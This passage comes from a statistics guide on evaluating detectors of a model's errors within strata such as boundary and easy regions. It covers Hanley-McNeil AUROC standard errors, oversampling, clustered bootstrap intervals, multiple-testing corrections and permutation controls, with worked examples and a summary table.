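4. Calculate the AUROC within each stratum and the recall and false-alarm rate at the planned threshold, with intervals.
5. Repeat the analysis with other cut-offs and report all the results.

*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a paper on software for comparing a model's performance across groups of patients, warns against choosing the groups after seeing the results. An evaluator who tries ten purity limits and reports only the one with the largest gap will probably find a gap even if the detector works equally well everywhere.

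The cut-offs are varied afterwards to check whether the conclusion still holds, rather than to find the best result. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) defined a badly outlined brain tumour in three ways, as a Dice score of at most 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and uncertainty detected the bad outlines well under all three. But the boundary results in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* depended on the band's radius.

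Some common measures aren't comparable between regions. The precision-recall curve plots the share of flagged inputs that are errors against the share of errors caught, and the area under it depends on how common errors are. In the example of 10,000 inputs, random scores would give an area of about 0.40 in the boundary region and 0.01 in the easy region. Sutariya and Petersen also warn that expected calibration error changes with sample size, even for equally well calibrated models.

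In the easy region, rounding can make the most confident outputs tie, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds very high softmax probabilities to exactly 1. Jaeger and colleagues found that this rounding affected 82% of the outputs of one CIFAR-10 classifier and lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. Calculating the probabilities with 64 bits removed nearly all of the ties.

### How many errors are enough?

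Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, give a way to estimate the standard error of an AUROC from its value and two counts. Let θ be the AUROC, n₁ the number of errors and n₀ the number of correct outputs. Then

standard error = √[(θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)) ÷ (n₁ × n₀)]

Q₁ is the chance that two random errors both outscore one random correct output, and Q₂ is the chance that one random error outscores two random correct outputs. Hanley and McNeil approximate them by

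Q₁ = θ ÷ (2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ² ÷ (1 + θ)

In the easy region, detector A has an AUROC of 0.95 with 90 errors and 8,910 correct outputs. Q₁ is 0.9048, Q₂ is 0.9256 and θ² is 0.9025, so the standard error is

√[(0.0475 + 89 × 0.0023 + 8,909 × 0.0231) ÷ 801,900] = 0.016

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 0.92 to 0.98. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of errors. With ten times as many correct outputs and the same 90 errors, the standard error would still be 0.016.

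With a tenth of the data, the region has 9 errors and 891 correct outputs, and the standard error is 0.051. The same calculation then gives an interval from 0.85 to 1.05, although an AUROC cannot exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil point out that estimates near 1 are skewed, which makes a symmetric interval unsuitable. Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back gives 0.70 to 0.99, so a detector with an observed AUROC of 0.95 on nine errors could be excellent or mediocre.

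The formula also gives a standard error of zero if every error scores higher than every correct output, even when there are only three errors. Sutariya and Petersen use a different method for such cases and for groups of 50 or fewer.

Hanley and McNeil's approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ assume a particular shape for the distributions of scores. They found that the shape made little difference, but it can matter when correct outputs far outnumber errors. For detector A in the easy region, normal curves of equal spread would give a standard error of about 0.010 instead of 0.016. The largest possible value is

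√[θ(1 − θ) ÷ the smaller of n₁ and n₀] = 0.023

This worst case occurs when each error scores either above all the correct outputs or below all of them. A detector that catches most errors but gives its lowest scores to a few confident ones comes close to it. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, simulated scores like these in groups with equal true AUROCs. Tests that used the Hanley-McNeil formula wrongly found a difference up to 31% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Tests that used the worst-case value did so at most 9% of the time.

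### Getting more errors from the easy region

The base model is nearly always right in the easy region, so there are usually too few errors to estimate a detector's performance precisely. Estimating an AUROC of 0.95 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 230 errors. At an error rate of 1%, collecting that many requires labelling about 23,000 easy inputs.

An evaluator can oversample a stratum, which means including more of its inputs than occur naturally. Sutariya and Petersen did this with five racial groups, drawing up to 35 positive chest X-rays per group for each of 11 labels. Random oversampling of a whole stratum doesn't bias the AUROC within it, but it changes the pooled AUROC. If a test set had 5,000 inputs from each region of the example, detector A's pooled AUROC would be 0.81 instead of 0.954. The evaluator can recover the original figure by using the natural shares of errors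 and correct outputs in the decomposition given earlier.

Oversampling the easy region as a whole helps little in this example, since it already supplies 90% of the inputs. A better method is to look within it for outputs that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a system has produced 90,000 easy outputs, of which 900 are wrong, and the evaluator can label 9,000. A random sample would contain about 90 errors. Suppose also that a second, independent detector places 600 of the 900 errors among its 9,000 most suspect outputs. Labelling half of those 9,000 and spending the other 4,500 labels on the remaining 81,000 gives about 317 errors:

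| Source | Outputs | Labelled | Errors found | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspect | 9,000 | 4,500 | 300 | 2 |
| The rest | 81,000 | 4,500 | about 17 | 18 |

Each labelled output has a weight equal to the number of outputs it represents. The evaluator calculates AUROC as before but weights each pair by the product of its two members' weights. Without the weights, the result would mostly describe errors that the second detector can already find.

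The gain is smaller than it looks from the total of 317 errors, because the 17 errors from the rest stand for a third of all errors, and chance variation among them has a large effect. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of equally weighted errors is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that gives about 123, which is still better than 90.

### When outputs are related

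The Hanley-McNeil formula treats every output as independent, but images of one patient, answers to one question and runs of one task usually are not. A clustered bootstrap accounts for this dependence. With a test set of 500 questions, the evaluator draws 500 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and includes all the answers to a question each time it is drawn. The evaluator recalculates every figure on this sample and repeats the process, often 1,000 or 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each figure form its 95% interval.

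If an image contains both boundary and easy pixels, each draw of that image should include both. The same draws then give an interval for each region and for the gap between them.

Lotfinia and colleagues measured what happens when an evaluator ignores such links. They took models that detect diseases in chest X-rays and randomly reassigned the patients' recorded race, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. Tests at the 5% level should then find a difference about 5% of the time:

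| Measure | Resampling patients | Treating images as independent |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 6% | 13% |
| Recall | 7% | 21% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 52% |

Ignoring the grouping of images by patient probably affects the false-positive rate most, because one patient's images tend to have similar scores and fall on the same side of a threshold. An evaluator who reports false alarms by region therefore needs the clustered bootstrap even more than one who reports only AUROC. DeLong's method, a common way to calculate AUROC intervals, also ignores this grouping, as *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) notes.

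Intervals computed by resampling patients can be wide even in large test sets. In *IMPACT-Seg*, entropy had an AUROC of 0.64 near the edges of structures, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.71.

Some resamples may contain no errors from a small stratum, which leaves its AUROC undefined. If a stratum has only two errors, from unrelated inputs, about 14% of resamples will contain neither. Sutariya and Petersen prevent this by resampling errors and correct outputs separately. If many resamples are unusable, the strata are probably too fine. When Lotfinia and colleagues divided patients by hospital, type of X-ray, age and race together, typically only 258 of 1,000 resamples were usable.

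### Comparing detectors and strata

Two detectors that score the same outputs tend to find the same errors easy or hard, so chance affects both AUROCs in similar ways. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves derived from the same cases* (1983), a follow-up to Hanley and McNeil's first paper, uses this correlation to reduce the standard error of the difference. If r is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates, then

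standard error of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Suppose two detectors are tested on the same inputs, and their AUROCs each have a standard error of 0.016 and a correlation of 0.6. The standard error of the difference between the AUROCs is then 0.014, compared with 0.023 for detectors tested on separate inputs. A difference of 0.03 is therefore about 2.1 standard errors instead of 1.3. When the inputs are shared, the evaluator can subtract one detector's AUROC from the other's in every bootstrap resample. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design in multi-image chest radiograph classification* (2026) compares models this way, with 2,000 resamples of 1,136 patients.

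Testing many strata raises the chance of a false finding. With ten independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false finding is 40%. Comparing every pair of ten strata would take 45 tests. Sutariya and Petersen reduce the number by comparing each group only with its opposite, and then apply the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false finding. For ten tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 10, the next below 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on until one fails. Lotfinia and colleagues use the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported.

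The gap between the best and worst strata is almost always above zero, so it needs particular care. In one hospital, Lotfinia and colleagues found a median AUROC gap of 0.060 between racial groups, but chance alone would have produced a gap of about 0.046, and none of the 117 models had a significant gap. They also report the smallest gap that would have been significant before correction, typically 0.082, so readers can see that the test could have missed a moderate difference.

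At the shared threshold, however, the gap in false-positive rates in that hospital was significant for 107 of the same 117 models, with a median of 12 extra false positives per 100 X-rays without the disease.

### Random strata as a control

Dividing a test set into small parts might change the average AUROC through chance or a flaw in the calculation. An evaluator can check for this by shuffling the stratum labels among the inputs and repeating the analysis. If a gap persists after shuffling, the stratifying rule did not cause it.

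Chen, Verma and colleagues (November 2026) used this control in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*. They trained models to predict patients' sex, age group and race from tissue images, which is ordinary prediction rather than error detection. Since some diseases are more common at certain ages, a model might predict age well just by recognising the disease. They therefore grouped cases with similar diagnoses and compared the average AUROC within groups with the pooled AUROC. The within-group average was lower by 0.022 for age, 0.012 for race and 0.010 for sex. With shuffled groups, the average change was only 0.0006, so the drops came from grouping by diagnosis and not from dividing the data. A different number of groups gave similar drops of 0.020, 0.011 and 0.009.

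In the example of 10,000 inputs, a shuffled "boundary region" would be a random tenth of the test set, with about 49 errors. Detector A's AUROC there would average about 0.954, far above its 0.5 in the real boundary region. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how large a gap chance can produce. This is a permutation test, and *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) explains that it works because group labels are arbitrary if the groups do not really differ. But the real region has 400 errors, so its AUROC is less variable than that of a shuffled one. Sutariya and Petersen allow for such differences by dividing each gap by its estimated standard error. If related inputs share a stratum label, the evaluator should shuffle whole patients or questions.

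The control cannot show that the detector is at fault, because even a perfect detector can have a gap that disappears with random strata. In the earlier table of error probabilities, a perfect detector had an AUROC of 0.722 overall and 0.534 in the hardest band. Shuffling the bands would bring the AUROC in each band to about 0.722. An evaluator therefore still needs an estimate of the attainable AUROC.

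### Keeping the base model fixed

AUROC can't fairly compare detectors that change the base model. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate this with three detectors that give identical scores to the same images. The detector whose training produced the worst classifier gets the highest AUROC.

The same can happen within a region. Detector B has an AUROC of 0.90 on the boundary region's 400 errors and 600 correct outputs. Suppose a change in training makes the model wrong on 200 more of those inputs, chosen at random, and B now scores all 200 above every correct output. B's AUROC rises to

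(400 × 0.90 + 200 × 1) ÷ 600 = 0.93

B has not become better at finding the original errors, while the base model's error rate in the region has risen from 40% to 60%. If the evaluator defines the regions by the model's own margin, retraining also moves inputs between regions.

In Jaeger and colleagues' experiments, the detector ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than a dropout-based score on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But training with dropout made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout system had the lower (better) area under the risk-coverage curve, with 0.0670 against ConfidNet's 0.0727 on CIFAR-100 and 0.00523 against 0.00532 on CIFAR-10.

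To compare detectors, an evaluator should save one base model's outputs and have every detector score them. If a method has to change the model, the evaluator can instead compare the complete systems' selective risk at the same coverage, in regions that don't depend on either model.

### What to report

The table below reports the example in full. In this example, the boundary region contains the inputs on which fewer than 80% of annotators agree, and a reviewer checks the 5% of outputs with the highest scores. The intervals use the Hanley-McNeil formula and assume that the inputs are independent. Within each region, the comparison value is the better detector's AUROC, which shows that roughly that value or higher is attainable. For all inputs combined, the comparison value is the AUROC of a detector that only recognises which region an input is in.

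| Stratum and detector | Inputs | Errors | AUROC (95% interval) | Comparison value | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary (agreement below 80%), A | 1,000 | 400 | 0.50 (0.46 to 0.54) | 0.90 | 50% | 50% |
| Boundary (agreement below 80%), B | 1,000 | 400 | 0.90 (0.88 to 0.92) | 0.90 | about 87% | about 25% |
| Easy (agreement 80% or above), A | 9,000 | 90 | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.98) | 0.95 | 0% | 0% |
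| Easy (agreement 80% or above), B | 9,000 | 90 | 0.60 (0.54 to 0.66) | 0.95 | 0% | 0% |
| All inputs (pooled), A | 10,000 | 490 | 0.954 (0.94 to 0.97) | 0.877 | 41% | 3.2% |
| All inputs (pooled), B | 10,000 | 490 | 0.914 (0.90 to 0.93) | 0.877 | about 71% | about 1.6% |
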